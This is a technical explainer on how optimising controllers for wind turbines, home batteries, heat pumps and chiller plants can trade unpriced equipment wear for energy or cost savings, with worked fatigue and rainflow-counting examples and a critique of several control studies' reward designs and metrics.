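# Unpriced equipment wear in controllers that optimise for energy or cost

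## How a controller's savings can wear out its equipment

Automatic controllers run heat pumps, chillers, grid batteries, wind turbines and power stations. This software decides, every few seconds or minutes, how hard the machine should work. An optimising controller makes whichever decision gives the best value of its objective, usually the energy the machine uses or the money it earns. The objective often leaves out wear, the lasting loss of a machine's remaining life or capacity that comes from how the machine is run (battery engineers tend to call it degradation). Wear also costs money, but years later, when the owner has to replace a compressor or a gearbox. A controller whose objective omits that cost will accept extra wear for any energy saving or gain in income, however small.

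In gusty weather, a wind turbine's controller can catch a little more energy by twisting the blades and changing the torque with which the generator holds back the rotor as each gust arrives. The meter records this gain the same day. But twisting the blades also changes the push of the wind on the rotor, and with it the load on the tower and the blades, as Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski (2014) point out in *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control*. The tower may then sway a little further or more often, which would slightly shorten the life of the steel at its foot without registering on any meter.

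### What an optimising controller works with

A controller's objective is the quantity it minimises or maximises, such as the income from a turbine's electricity or the electricity bill of a household with a battery. Within the objective, a large enough gain in one place makes up for a loss in another. A constraint is a limit, such as a top speed for the rotor, that the controller must respect however much it would gain by crossing it. In practice, designers soften some constraints, because a gust will sometimes push a rotor past its limit. Loew and Bottasso (2022), in *Lidar-assisted model predictive control of wind turbine fatigue via online rainflow counting*, allow the overshoot but penalise it very steeply.

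A controller's horizon is how far ahead it counts the consequences of an action. Loew and Bottasso's turbine controller has a horizon of at most eight seconds. The home-battery controller in *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) plans one day at a time, in 96 15-minute steps.

Consequences beyond the horizon have no effect on a controller's decision, which causes problems even when wear is not involved. A turbine controller that looks a few seconds ahead can raise its income by braking the rotor and selling the energy stored in its spin. The slower rotor then captures less energy from the wind, but this loss falls after the horizon has ended. Loew and Bottasso avoid this problem by rewarding the energy that the rotor takes from the wind instead of the electricity that leaves the generator. Wear is harder to account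 for, because the twenty years over which steel wears out are about eighty million times as long as an eight-second horizon.

Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way of planning over a horizon. At each step, the controller estimates the machine's current state, uses a simplified model of the machine to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and picks the one that scores best on the objective without breaking a constraint. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the new state. The model has to be small enough for the controller to finish planning in time. In *Adaptive economic wind turbine control*, for example, Anand and Bottasso (2026) plan with an eight-variable model and test the controller on a 33-variable simulation of a 5-megawatt turbine.

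Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a controller by trial and error. A learning program, called the agent, tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training shifts it towards the actions that collect the most reward over time, so the reward defines the controller's objective. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues trained such an agent as a comparison for their own method. Every 15 minutes it received forecasts of sunshine, demand and prices, along with the battery's charge and the time, then chose whether to charge, discharge or idle, and at what power. Its reward was the negative of the electricity cost, minus a charge for wear at the end of the day.

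Neither model predictive control (MPC) nor reinforcement learning accounts for equipment wear if the designer leaves it out of the objective. An MPC controller with a better model, or an agent with longer training, will find more occasions when it can increase income by wearing out the equipment faster.

### How repeated loading uses up life

Fatigue is damage that builds up in a material under repeated loading, even when no single load would break it. Tiny cracks start at a weld, a hole or a flaw and grow a little with each cycle, until the remaining material can no longer carry the load. Temperature changes can also cause fatigue, without any outside force. When a thick metal part warms quickly, its surface expands before its interior does. This strains the metal, and the strain reverses when the part cools. Switching equipment on and off often combines these effects, since each start of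 a large motor jolts it with torque and draws a burst of current that heats the windings. Ten short runs can therefore wear a machine more than one long run of the same total length.

The wind industry developed its methods of fatigue analysis because blades and blade joints were failing at unexpectedly high rates, according to *On the Fatigue Analysis of Wind Turbines* (Sutherland, 1999).

The basic measurement is simple. A laboratory loads a specimen back and forth by a constant amount until it breaks, notes the number of cycles, and repeats the test with larger and smaller loads. The resulting curve of cycles to failure against load is the S–N curve, or Wöhler curve, after the engineer August Wöhler, who studied railway axles in the 1860s. For many materials it follows a power law, which Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski write as

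sᵏ N = K

where s is the size of the stress cycle, N is the number of cycles to failure, and k and K are constants of the material. The exponent k matters most. Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski use k = 4 for steel, so that doubling the stress divides the life by 16. Loew and Bottasso give 5 for the steel of their tower at low stresses, and there the same doubling divides it by 32. Engineers add corrections for other influences. A part under a steady pull tires sooner than one whose stress swings evenly around zero, and *FLOAT* (2026), a study of tower design for floating wind turbines, includes a factor for thick plates.

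Real machines go through cycles of many sizes, and the Palmgren–Miner rule adds them up. Arvid Palmgren published it in 1924 in a paper on the life of ball bearings, and Milton Miner in 1945 in one on cumulative fatigue damage. If a part goes through nᵢ cycles of size i, and would survive Nᵢ cycles of that size alone, its total damage is

D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

Each term is a share of the part's life, and engineers expect failure at around D = 1. The rule ignores the order of the loads, which can matter. For example, a single heavy load can slow the later growth of a crack. Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski list this omission among the rule's weaknesses and say the rule is popular because it is simple. *FLOAT* still uses it in 2026.

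Suppose a part survives either 10,000 large cycles or 1,000,000 small ones. If the number of cycles it survives falls with the fourth power of the swing size, the large swing only needs to be about 3.2 times the small one to produce this difference. One large cycle a day uses 1/10,000 of the part's life each day, which is twice the damage of fifty small cycles a day (50/1,000,000, or 1/20,000).

If the part costs €50,000, a large cycle uses up €5 of it and a small cycle uses up five cents. If a controller adds one large cycle a day because doing so earns €3, the daily account shows a gain of €3, but the owner loses €2 once wear is included. Over a year, the account shows €1,095 of income from the added cycles, which use up €1,825 of the part. Adding the large cycle to fifty small cycles a day shortens the part's life from about 55 years to about 18.

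The owner loses these euros only if they would have used the life that the large cycles took from the part. If the owner scraps the whole machine after 15 years, the part outlasts it with or without the large cycles, so the extra wear costs nothing.

### Counting cycles in an irregular record

The cycles in the worked example were already sorted into large and small. In a real tower, small swings in stress occur within larger ones, so counting cycles requires a definition of a cycle. ASTM International's *Standard Practices for Cycle Counting in Fatigue Analysis* covers several methods that define a cycle differently. The most widely used is rainflow counting, which Tatsuo Endo and colleagues introduced in Japan in the late 1960s and which is named for its resemblance to rain running down a pagoda roof.

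The procedure first reduces the record to its turning points, the peaks and valleys. The usual theory assumes that neither the path between these points nor the speed along it affects the damage. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (2017) applies one version of the procedure to a battery's charge. This version compares the three swings between four consecutive turning points. If the middle swing is no larger than either of its neighbours, it counts as one full cycle, and its two points are removed from the record. Otherwise the test moves forward one point. When there are no more full cycles to count, each remaining swing counts as half a cycle.

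Here is the procedure on six turning points, with stress in megapascals (MPa): 0, 80, 30, 60, 10, 100.

| Points left in the record | Four points tested | Their three swings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 80, 30, 60, 10, 100 | 0, 80, 30, 60 | 80, 50, 30 | The middle swing is larger than the last, so move along |
| 0, 80, 30, 60, 10, 100 | 80, 30, 60, 10 | 50, 30, 50 | Count a full cycle of 30 and drop the points 30 and 60 |
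| 0, 80, 10, 100 | 0, 80, 10, 100 | 80, 70, 90 | Count a full cycle of 70 and drop the points 80 and 10 |
| 0, 100 | none | 100 | Count half a cycle of 100 |

The idea is that after a small dip during a larger climb, the metal continues along the larger path as if the dip had not happened.

If we divide each swing by 10 to keep the numbers small and use an exponent of 4, the full cycle of 30 does 3⁴ = 81 units of damage, the full cycle of 70 does 2,401, and the half cycle of 100 does 5,000, for a total of 7,482. Two thirds of the damage comes from the slow rise from 0 to 100, which is hard to spot in the raw series because the values repeatedly fall back on the way up.

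A cruder method treats each of the five swings in the raw series as half a cycle. That gives 5,994 units, a fifth too low. The error is always an underestimate when damage grows faster than the size of the swing. *Storage Degradation Aware Economic Dispatch* (2020) proves, for batteries, that the crude count never gives a higher cost than rainflow.

This error is serious in a controller because an optimiser can exploit it. Suppose the stress has to go from 0 to 100. If it climbs smoothly, both methods calculate 5,000 units of wear. If it dips briefly from 50 to 45 on the way up, rainflow still gives 5,000, but the crude count treats the path as two medium climbs and a trivial dip, and gives 770. An optimiser that uses the crude count can therefore cut its calculated wear by 85% by adding a dip that doesn't reduce the actual wear on the steel.

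### Three ways of bringing wear in

For the €50,000 part, the basic ways of making a controller take account of wear look like this:

- Hard limit: maximise earnings, with at most one large cycle a week.
- Tuned penalty: maximise earnings − w × movement, where the designer picks the number w.
- Price in money: maximise earnings − €50,000 × D.

To set a hard limit, the designer has to know how much use the machine can safely take. To tune a penalty, the designer needs a type of movement or a switching count that rises and falls with the damage, and enough trial runs to find a sensible value for the weight w. To put a price on wear, the designer must know how much of the machine's life each cycle uses and what that life is worth.

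A limit is easy to state and check, but it ignores money. The controller will use its weekly allowance on a cycle that earns €3 and costs €5, and then have none left for one that would have earned €40. A limit may still be what the owner wants if the aim is a fixed service life, and Loew and Bottasso note that fatigue itself can be the quantity limited. Designers also combine methods. Anand and Bottasso include tower fatigue as a monetary cost in their controller, and also cap the rate at which the generator's torque may change, to protect the drivetrain.

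To limit tower fatigue, controllers usually penalise the speed at which the tower's top moves. Loew and Bottasso object that such stand-ins reduce something related to damage instead of the damage itself, and that the penalty and the energy are in different units, so the designer has no basis for weighing one against the other. A speed penalty also penalises a fast swing more than a slow one of the same size, although in fatigue theory both do the same damage. The speed penalty is still useful. When Loew and Bottasso simulated a single gust, a controller with this penalty moved the blades in much the same way as one that penalised fatigue damage directly. Penalising fatigue directly worked better in turbulent wind, especially when the measurements of the oncoming wind were poor.

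Pricing wear should remove the need to tune its weight against income, since both are then in the same currency. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues make this argument for batteries, and Anand and Bottasso make it for turbines. But in their 2022 tests, Loew and Bottasso still tuned a weight on the fatigue cost, although the cost was already in euros. Anand and Bottasso dropped the weight, but their published objective squares the revenue and the fatigue costs before combining them. A euro of fatigue then offsets a euro of revenue only when the two totals are equal.

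How wear is priced also matters. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues tried a flat price for every kilowatt-hour the battery delivers, which ignores the extra wear from deep cycles. On ten test days, the flat price resulted in $1.29 of wear, compared with $0.58 under a price that rises with cycle depth, and the saving on the electricity bill was three cents.

Pricing wear also protects only the parts whose wear is priced. Loew and Bottasso's objective includes fatigue in the tower but not in the blades or the drivetrain, and they warn that the extra blade and torque movements affect both. Anand and Bottasso also price the tower's fatigue, using its purchase cost, but leave out repairs and breakdowns because they lack data linking loads to failures.

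### Why rainflow damage is awkward to optimise

An electricity bill adds up a separate cost for each quarter-hour step, but the rainflow damage from one step depends on the whole path around it.

If the last climb in the six turning points stopped at 80 MPa instead of 100, the total would fall from 7,482 units to 4,530, so the final 20 MPa add 2,952. A 20 MPa climb in a tower that had otherwise stood still would add only 8. The final 20 MPa add so much more here because they widen a swing that has been open since the start of the record.

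When the stress falls from 80 to 30, the damage from that fall also depends on later steps. If the stress then rose straight to 100, the fall would belong to a cycle of 50. In the actual series, the stress later drops to 10, so the fall becomes part of a cycle of 70, which does almost four times the damage.

Rainflow counting is also hard to use in optimisation software. Most such software looks for the direction in which a small change reduces the quantity being minimised. Rainflow counting is a set of if-then rules and loops, as Loew and Bottasso explain, and a slight change in the path can alter which points pair up. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (2017) adds that no formula exists for it, and that the simplified versions that fit into an optimisation introduce errors. In 2014, Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski still classed rainflow counting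 as a tool for evaluating a controller after it has run.

Loew and Bottasso's controller counts stress cycles just before each round of planning. The count covers the predicted stress over the next few seconds and a short list of past turning points whose cycles are still open. The optimiser then moves the future peaks and valleys up or down while the pairing of the points stays fixed. The list lets an eight-second plan account for some swings that began long before it. In practical tests, the list stayed well below 100 entries.

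When the method included the list of past points, an exponent of 5 gave unsatisfactory results, and Loew and Bottasso used 2, which suits the software better. With an exponent of 2, doubling a swing quadruples the penalty, while the damage to the steel grows 32-fold. The controller therefore still penalises the largest swings too little relative to the small ones.

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues train a neural network to control a battery. A small enough change to the path leaves the pairing unchanged, so they can calculate exactly how the damage responds to a change at each turning point. Between turning points the exact response is zero, which can't guide the training, so they blend in a cruder step-by-step measure. Over 3,650 battery-days, the network's total costs were 3.33% higher than those of a conventional optimiser with an approximate wear charge, but it took 62 seconds where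 the optimiser took 9.7 hours.

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues also tested an RL agent, whose total cost on the ten test days was 17.9% above the conventional optimiser's after a correction for impossible plans. The agent saved $0.42 in battery wear ($0.16 against $0.58) but spent $5.63 more on electricity. Because a day's wear depends on how the battery is used over the whole day, the agent received the entire wear cost at the last of its 96 steps, with little to show which earlier decisions had caused it. The researchers attribute the poor result to this delay, which they say kept the agent from holding a steady pattern of charging and discharging. One agent tested on ten days is weak evidence about RL in general.

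Some kinds of wear don't have this problem. If a designer assigns a fixed cost to each compressor start, the controller incurs that cost when the compressor starts, regardless of what happens before or after. These costs add up step by step, like electricity costs, so an ordinary optimiser can handle them without counting cycles.

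## Charging a heat-pump controller for each compressor start

Heat pumps are a natural place to try a fixed charge per start, because each start does some damage and a controller that decides when the compressor runs can easily count its starts.

### Why starting is hard on a compressor

A heat pump's compressor squeezes cold refrigerant vapour until it is hot enough to heat the house. The refrigerant then passes through a narrow valve, which lowers its pressure, and picks up more heat outdoors. While the compressor runs, it keeps one side of this circuit at high pressure and the other at low pressure. Once it stops, refrigerant usually seeps through the valve until the pressures on the two sides are equal. Refrigerant also drifts towards the coldest part of the circuit. In winter this may be the compressor, where the refrigerant dissolves in the oil.

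At the next start, the pressure around the oil drops suddenly and the dissolved refrigerant boils out, like fizzy water foaming when the bottle is opened. The foam carries oil out of the compressor and into the pipes. The bearings then run on a thin film of diluted oil until the circulating refrigerant brings the rest back. If the compressor stops again after a few minutes, the oil may not have returned, and several short runs in a row can leave the bearings with less and less oil. If the compressor restarts before the pressures have levelled out, the motor also has to turn against the remaining difference, which takes more torque and current. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) names refrigerant migration, oil return and pressure equalisation as the processes that lower efficiency at each start, and calls the accumulated number of starts a main cause of wear.

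Short-cycling, or switching the compressor on and off at intervals too short for the machine, also wastes electricity, because the compressor has to rebuild the pressure difference before the house gets its full heat. The review of measurements in *Large-scale monitoring of residential heat pump cycling using smart meter data* (Brudermueller, Kreft and colleagues, 2023) includes a heat pump that took three minutes to reach 90% of its steady output, and estimates of the energy lost through short cycles that range from 5% to 30%. Unlike the lost compressor life, this waste shows up on the electricity bill, so a controller that minimises the bill will take it into account if its model includes the slow start.

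A fixed-speed heat pump that delivers 10 kW to a house that needs 4 kW has to be off 60% of the time. An inverter-driven heat pump uses electronics to vary its motor's speed, so it can run steadily at 40% of capacity instead. It can also start slowly, which avoids the burst of current that a fixed-speed motor draws at startup. But it can't run steadily below a minimum speed, which Ahmed and colleagues put at 10–20% of capacity. On a mild day, when the house needs less than that, it has to cycle on and off too.

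### A reward that includes compressor wear

In August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published an experiment on a simulated house from BOPTEST, a set of virtual buildings on which researchers compare controllers. The house is in Brussels and has floor heating and a 15 kW inverter-driven heat pump. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets the compressor to a share of its capacity between 0 and 1, and receives this reward:

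reward = −(discomfort + electricity cost + wear)

Discomfort is measured in kelvin-hours, so an hour at one degree outside the comfort range counts as 1. Electricity and wear are measured in euros. All three terms have the same weight, so a kelvin-hour of discomfort counts as much in the reward as €1 of electricity or wear.

The researchers calculated the wear term by dividing the price of a replacement compressor, about €2,000, by a rated life of 150,000 starts, which gives €0.0133 per start. Under the Palmgren–Miner rule, this treats every start as a cycle of the same size. They added a surcharge for starts less than an hour apart, but the paper does not give its size.

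A controller can avoid the wear charge altogether by never running the compressor, which would leave the house freezing and very uncomfortable, or by never stopping it, as an inverter-driven heat pump ideally does.

The researchers trained one agent with each of two common RL algorithms, soft actor–critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SAC rewards the agent for varying its choices and reuses old experience. PPO learns only from the latest trials and limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. Both agents trained for five million steps on a fast, approximate model of the house, then controlled the BOPTEST house for two fortnights, one around the day of peak heat demand and one around a typical heating day. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), which uses the same test house, dates these periods to late January and late April.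 The baseline is the controller that comes with the house.

| Fortnight | Controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Electricity cost as published (€) | Wear charge (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Baseline | 1.07 | 8.38 | 0.909 | 0.20 |
| Peak | SAC | 0 | 0.78 | 1.013 | 0 |
| Peak | PPO | 4.29 | 6.88 | 0.631 | 0.80 |
| Typical | Baseline | 1.50 | 9.45 | 0.413 | 0.28 |
| Typical | SAC | 0 | 6.32 | 0.631 | 0 |
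| Typical | PPO | 2.64 | 9.09 | 0.255 | 0.49 |

By the paper's count, SAC's compressor started once and never stopped. In the peak fortnight, discomfort fell by 90.7% and the electricity cost rose by 11.5%, which are the figures given in the abstract. The trade-off was much worse in the typical fortnight, when discomfort fell by a third and the cost rose by 53%.

The PPO agent switched the compressor between off and full power. It kept the compressor off for 61% of the peak fortnight and 82% of the typical one, and started it roughly two to four times as often as the baseline. Discomfort was slightly lower than under the baseline in both fortnights, although Ahmed and colleagues attribute the agent's low costs to under-heating.

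The researchers report no run without the wear term, so the experiment can't show that charging for starts reduced the number of starts. There is also some reason to doubt that it did. The reward penalises one start only as much as 48 seconds at one degree too cold. Avoiding a start by keeping the compressor running also uses extra electricity, because a fan and a circulation pump run whenever the compressor does. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), who modelled the same heat pump in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, put the combined power of the fan and pump at 531 W. At about €0.25 per kilowatt-hour, between the day and night rates that *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* lists for the house, running both for six minutes costs as much as the charge for one start.

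The controller acts in 15-minute steps. Leaving the surcharge aside, switching off and paying for the restart is therefore cheaper even if the house needs no heat for only one step. An agent that minimised the whole household's costs well would stop the compressor quite often. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the SAC agent's behaviour to its bonus for varied choices, which discourages an agent from settling at either end of the range. If they are right, the SAC agent might have kept the compressor on without any charge for wear.

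### When a compressor counts as running

The wear term counts a start when the command rises above 0.001, or 0.1% of capacity. SAC's commands fell as low as 0.7% on the peak day and 0.1% on the typical day. A real compressor can't run at 0.1%, which for a 15 kW heat pump is about 15 W of heat, delivered using a fan and a pump that draw 531 W.

These low points might have been rare, but SAC's average command was also low. In the typical fortnight it was 9.8% of capacity, just under the 10–20% that Ahmed and colleagues give as the minimum for a real inverter. A real heat pump would have had to stop and restart for part of that fortnight, or else overheat the house. The researchers acknowledge that their threshold is permissive and that one set at the real minimum would be a stricter test. "Zero starts" here means that the command never reached zero, and a real compressor following SAC's commands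 would probably still have cycled.

The researchers also defined starts differently for the baseline, inferring them from its power use and counting the compressor as on above 50 W. If the compressor's power falls in proportion to the command, and full output takes about 5 kW of electricity, a command of 0.1% draws about 5 W. Under the baseline's rule, SAC's compressor would have counted as off at such moments and as starting again afterwards.

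Owners who monitor real heat pumps have the same difficulty. *HeatpumpMonitor.org starts & starts per hour*, a discussion on the OpenEnergyMonitor forum, describes a website that counted a start whenever a heat pump's consumption rose past 100 W. One owner objected that their machine draws 180 W when only the circulation pump is on, so the site would count compressor starts that never happened.

Other controllers for the BOPTEST house have a more realistic lower limit. *What price to pay?* (2025) includes a model predictive controller that accounts for the heat pump's minimum operating power, and Liebeskind and colleagues require at least 2% of capacity whenever the compressor is on. With a constraint like this in the simulation, an agent could not avoid starts by running the compressor at almost no power.

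### How much life a start uses

The PPO agent started the compressor 4.29 times a day, the highest rate in the experiment. At that rate, a compressor rated for 150,000 starts would last about 96 years. If the owner replaces the heat pump after 20 years for some other reason, the agent will have used about a fifth of the rated starts. On these figures, the extra starts cost the owner nothing, because the compressor is discarded before it wears out, as with the €50,000 part in a machine scrapped early.

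Real heat pumps start more often than the baseline in the test house. Brudermueller and colleagues analysed smart-meter data from 503 Swiss homes over 21 months and found about five cycles a day when the outdoor temperature averaged 12 °C, and about twelve at 0 °C. Larger heat pumps had more and shorter cycles, perhaps because some were too big for their houses. The true numbers may be higher, since the meters recorded every 15 minutes and two very short runs in a row could look like one. But even at twelve starts a day all year, it would take 34 years to reach 150,000 starts.

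The rating is uncertain, and Ahmed and colleagues cite no source for it. In a forum thread called *How many compressor starts per year*, one owner reports 3,579 starts in nearly two years, or about five a day, and calculates that the machine will reach 20,000 starts after about 11 years. The owner does not know whether that is good or bad, so the thread is weak evidence for a lower rating. A rating of 20,000 would raise the price of a start from 1.3 cents to 10 cents.

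A flat price per start also ignores the time between starts, which is much of what makes short-cycling harmful. Twelve starts spread over a day leave time for the oil to return and the pressures to level out, but twelve starts in two hours may not. At €0.0133 each, both patterns cost 16 cents. The paper's surcharge for starts less than an hour apart partly accounts for this difference. But with 15-minute steps, two starts are always at least half an hour apart, so the experiment can't produce the runs of a few minutes that worry engineers most. Manufacturers usually prevent those with minimum run times.

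A price per start that rose as runs and pauses got shorter would better reflect how compressors wear. Setting such a price would require data on how compressors fail under different cycling patterns, which Ahmed and colleagues do not have. Their price per start is best read as an average over whatever mix of starts the rating assumes.

### Whether avoided starts pay for the extra electricity

Ahmed and colleagues argue that SAC's extra electricity is worth its cost. In the peak fortnight, SAC avoided 15 starts, worth €0.20 at their price, and raised the electricity cost by €0.10.

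The €0.10 is the extra cost per square metre of floor. *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, part of the BOPTEST documentation from the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), defines operating cost as the total divided by the building's floor area. According to IBPSA's *Test Cases*, the house measures 12 by 16 metres, or 192 square metres. The extra electricity for the whole house therefore cost about €20, a hundred times the cost of the avoided wear.

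The energy figures confirm this reading. Ahmed and colleagues list 3.478 kWh for the baseline in the peak fortnight. If that were the total for the whole house, the fan and pump alone would use it up in under seven hours. Liebeskind and colleagues report an average of 2.50 kWh per square metre for a baseline controller in comparable fortnights.

In the typical fortnight, the extra electricity costs about €42, while the 21 avoided starts save €0.28 in wear. To break even, each avoided start would have to save €1.33 in the peak fortnight and €1.99 in the typical one. At those rates, a €2,000 compressor would fail after 1,000 to 1,500 starts, which many of the Swiss heat pumps would reach within a year.

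Some of the extra electricity made the house warmer, and a household may well think €20 is a fair price for a more comfortable fortnight in January. But other controllers have made the same house more comfortable while using less energy. *ThermoForce* (2026) reports an MPC controller that reduced discomfort by 33–84% and energy use by 4–9% compared with the built-in controller. In Liebeskind and colleagues' tests, which used different comfort ranges, SAC agents with a fairly high weight on comfort reduced discomfort by 78% and used 16% less energy than the baseline. Neither study counts compressor starts, so their controllers may have cycled the compressor more often.

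Part of SAC's extra consumption probably came from never switching off. Running the fan and pump without a break for two weeks takes about 178 kWh, and SAC used 182 kWh more than the baseline in the typical fortnight. The baseline also ran the fan and pump for some of that time, so continuous running can explain only part of the difference.

PPO's agent also looks better when electricity is costed for the whole house. In the peak fortnight, it saved about €53 of electricity compared with the baseline and made 45 more starts, which add €0.60 at the paper's price per start. A start would have to cost about €1.20, roughly ninety times the paper's price, before the extra wear cancelled the saving. The total of discomfort, whole-house electricity and the charge for starts is 129 for PPO, 183 for the baseline and 195 for SAC, where lower is better. With electricity per square metre instead, SAC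 scores best at 1.8, followed by PPO at 8.3 and the baseline at 9.5.

The paper's reward formula uses the heat pump's total power, which suggests that the objective was the whole household's bill. If so, the PPO agent, which the paper presents as the failure, did better on the stated objective than the SAC agent, and its frequent starts were a reasonable response to a very low price for wear.

### Penalising movement instead of starts

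Most researchers who want a learned controller to reduce wear on its equipment penalise changes in the command from one step to the next, instead of putting a price on wear. They assume that a smoother signal means less wear. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, developed an influential version for drones. They added two penalties to the training algorithm: one for choosing different actions at consecutive moments, and one for choosing different actions in nearly identical situations.

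An earlier learned controller for the same kind of drone sent such jittery signals that the motors could overheat. In test flights, its motors drew 22.87 amperes on average, while those of the smoothed controllers drew 4.86. The smoothed controllers were less accurate, with an average error in the drone's rotation rate of 9.28 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for the earlier one. Mysore and colleagues say that the motors also ran cooler and wore less, but they give no measurements of temperature or wear.

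Later work has mostly improved the smoothing. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the penalty on differences between consecutive actions and raises its weight gradually during training, so the agent can learn the task before it has to act smoothly. Across five simulated tasks with two algorithms, this reduced the paper's measure of jitter by 63% on average without lowering performance. Ahn, Lee and colleagues warn that putting such a penalty in the reward, instead of in the training algorithm, has sometimes made jitter worse when rewards are rare.

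*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) also applies the method to building control, adding a smoothness penalty to the reward to protect valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. One version of the penalty grows with the logarithm of the change, so an occasional large adjustment adds relatively little to it. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier paper by Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, a penalty on abrupt changes reduced equipment switching by 60% in a simulated two-zone building. The paper does not report the number of switching events or a measure of wear. The same penalty lowered the reward by 31% on a simulated running robot.

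Penalising changes in a compressor's command is a poor substitute for counting its starts. A penalty proportional to the change is the same for going from 0 to 10% of capacity as for going from 50 to 60%, although only the first involves a start. In the peak fortnight of the heat-pump experiment, SAC's command moved by 4.6% of capacity per step and the baseline's by 2.1%, yet SAC had no recorded starts and the baseline had 15.

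The smoothing studies also give reason to doubt that SAC is inherently gentler on equipment than PPO. Mysore and colleagues found that both algorithms produced relatively smooth control without a smoothness penalty. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, plain PPO was smoother than plain SAC in four of the five tasks. These studies used robots and simple simulated machines, and measured jitter rather than starts, so a heat pump could still behave differently. But Ahmed and colleagues report only one result per algorithm for each fortnight, with no repeated training runs to show how much the number of starts varies by chance.

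## Limiting chiller starts by rule

Operators of large cooling plants usually limit compressor starts with a rule, instead of adding a penalty for each start to the controller's objective, as Ahmed and colleagues did with a heat pump. For example, a rule may require a machine to stay on for at least an hour once it has started, even if stopping it sooner would save energy or money.

These plants cool water with refrigeration units called chillers. Pumps circulate the water through the building, where it takes up heat from the air, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A large building usually has several chillers, partly so that it still has cooling if one breaks down. The controller has to choose how many to run.

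### Why the most efficient number of chillers keeps changing

A running chiller uses some electricity however little it cools, so running two when one would do wastes power. But many chillers become less efficient near full capacity, so two at half load can use less electricity than one at full load. Boldocký, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control*, model a data-centre plant whose chillers can each remove 500 kW of heat. Each chiller draws a fixed 10 kW while it is on, plus the cooling it delivers divided by

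1 + 19.33q − 18.33q²

where q is the share of its capacity in use. This expression peaks at about 6.1 when the chiller is just over half loaded and falls to 2 at full load. Leaving out the pumps, the model gives these totals:

| Cooling load (kW) | Electricity with one chiller (kW) | Electricity with two chillers (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.5 | 68.4 |
| 380 | 84.5 | 86.7 |
| 390 | 89.2 | 87.8 |
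| 450 | 136.8 | 95.2 |

A controller that minimises energy alone would start the second chiller when the load rises above about 387 kW and stop it when the load falls back below that level. The second chiller saves 42 kW at a load of 450 kW but little more than 1 kW at 390 kW, and the controller would start it in either case. If the load hovered around 387 kW, the chiller could start and stop every few minutes while saving almost no energy. The model leaves out the extra electricity that a real start uses. Including it would prevent some of this switching.

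In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) measured the same pattern in a real plant, where two chillers used more energy than one at a load of around 200 tons, and less at 800 tons. (A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW.) The choice is harder when the chillers differ in size. For a commercial building in the tropics, *Feature Engineering Approach to Building Load Prediction* (2025) estimates a potential saving of 13.8%, mainly from running three 1,000-ton chillers at peak load instead of two 1,000-ton chillers and a 500-ton one.

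### The DeepMind and Trane trials

Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested a learned controller on two real cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Such field tests are uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a review in which under a quarter of studies on RL for building climate control had tested a controller in a real building.

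Every five minutes, the controller read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. The controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's power draw over the next 15 minutes under each combination, and how high or low certain sensor readings would go. The controller discarded any combination that broke a limit or was predicted to break one. It usually applied the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for differences between the networks' predictions. One time in twenty, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to gather data.

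The controller had 59 constraints on its settings, which it could never break, and 24 on the sensor readings. The researchers tolerated small violations of the constraints on readings because these depended on forecasts.

Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies these sites as the campus and the mixed-use complex, respectively. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the savings against an average plant might be larger. But the trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and the learned controller saved less when heat and demand were high.

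The reward did not include wear, and the researchers instead limited cycling with a rule that a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Switching a chiller off then required a forecast of whether the others could meet demand for the next two hours, while the controller's other decisions needed a forecast of only 5 to 15 minutes. The researchers therefore stopped using the learned model to choose how many chillers to run. They wrote rules for that choice, based on engineering knowledge and past data, and left the remaining settings to the model.

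The researchers also considered letting the controller choose the order in which the chillers start. Operators can change this order only every few weeks and must balance running time across the chillers over that period. The controller would have had to predict weeks ahead, so the researchers left this decision out of the trial.

The learned model made neither of these decisions, so the trials provide little evidence about how a learned controller treats chillers when it can save energy by wearing them out. The savings that Luo and colleagues explain came from other changes, such as running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers needed less power.

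Luo and colleagues report energy use and how often the sensor readings stayed within their limits, but not starts, running hours or maintenance costs. Both controllers ran the same chillers on alternate days, so nobody could have told from later breakdowns which one wore them faster. But the researchers could have compared the number of starts on each controller's days.

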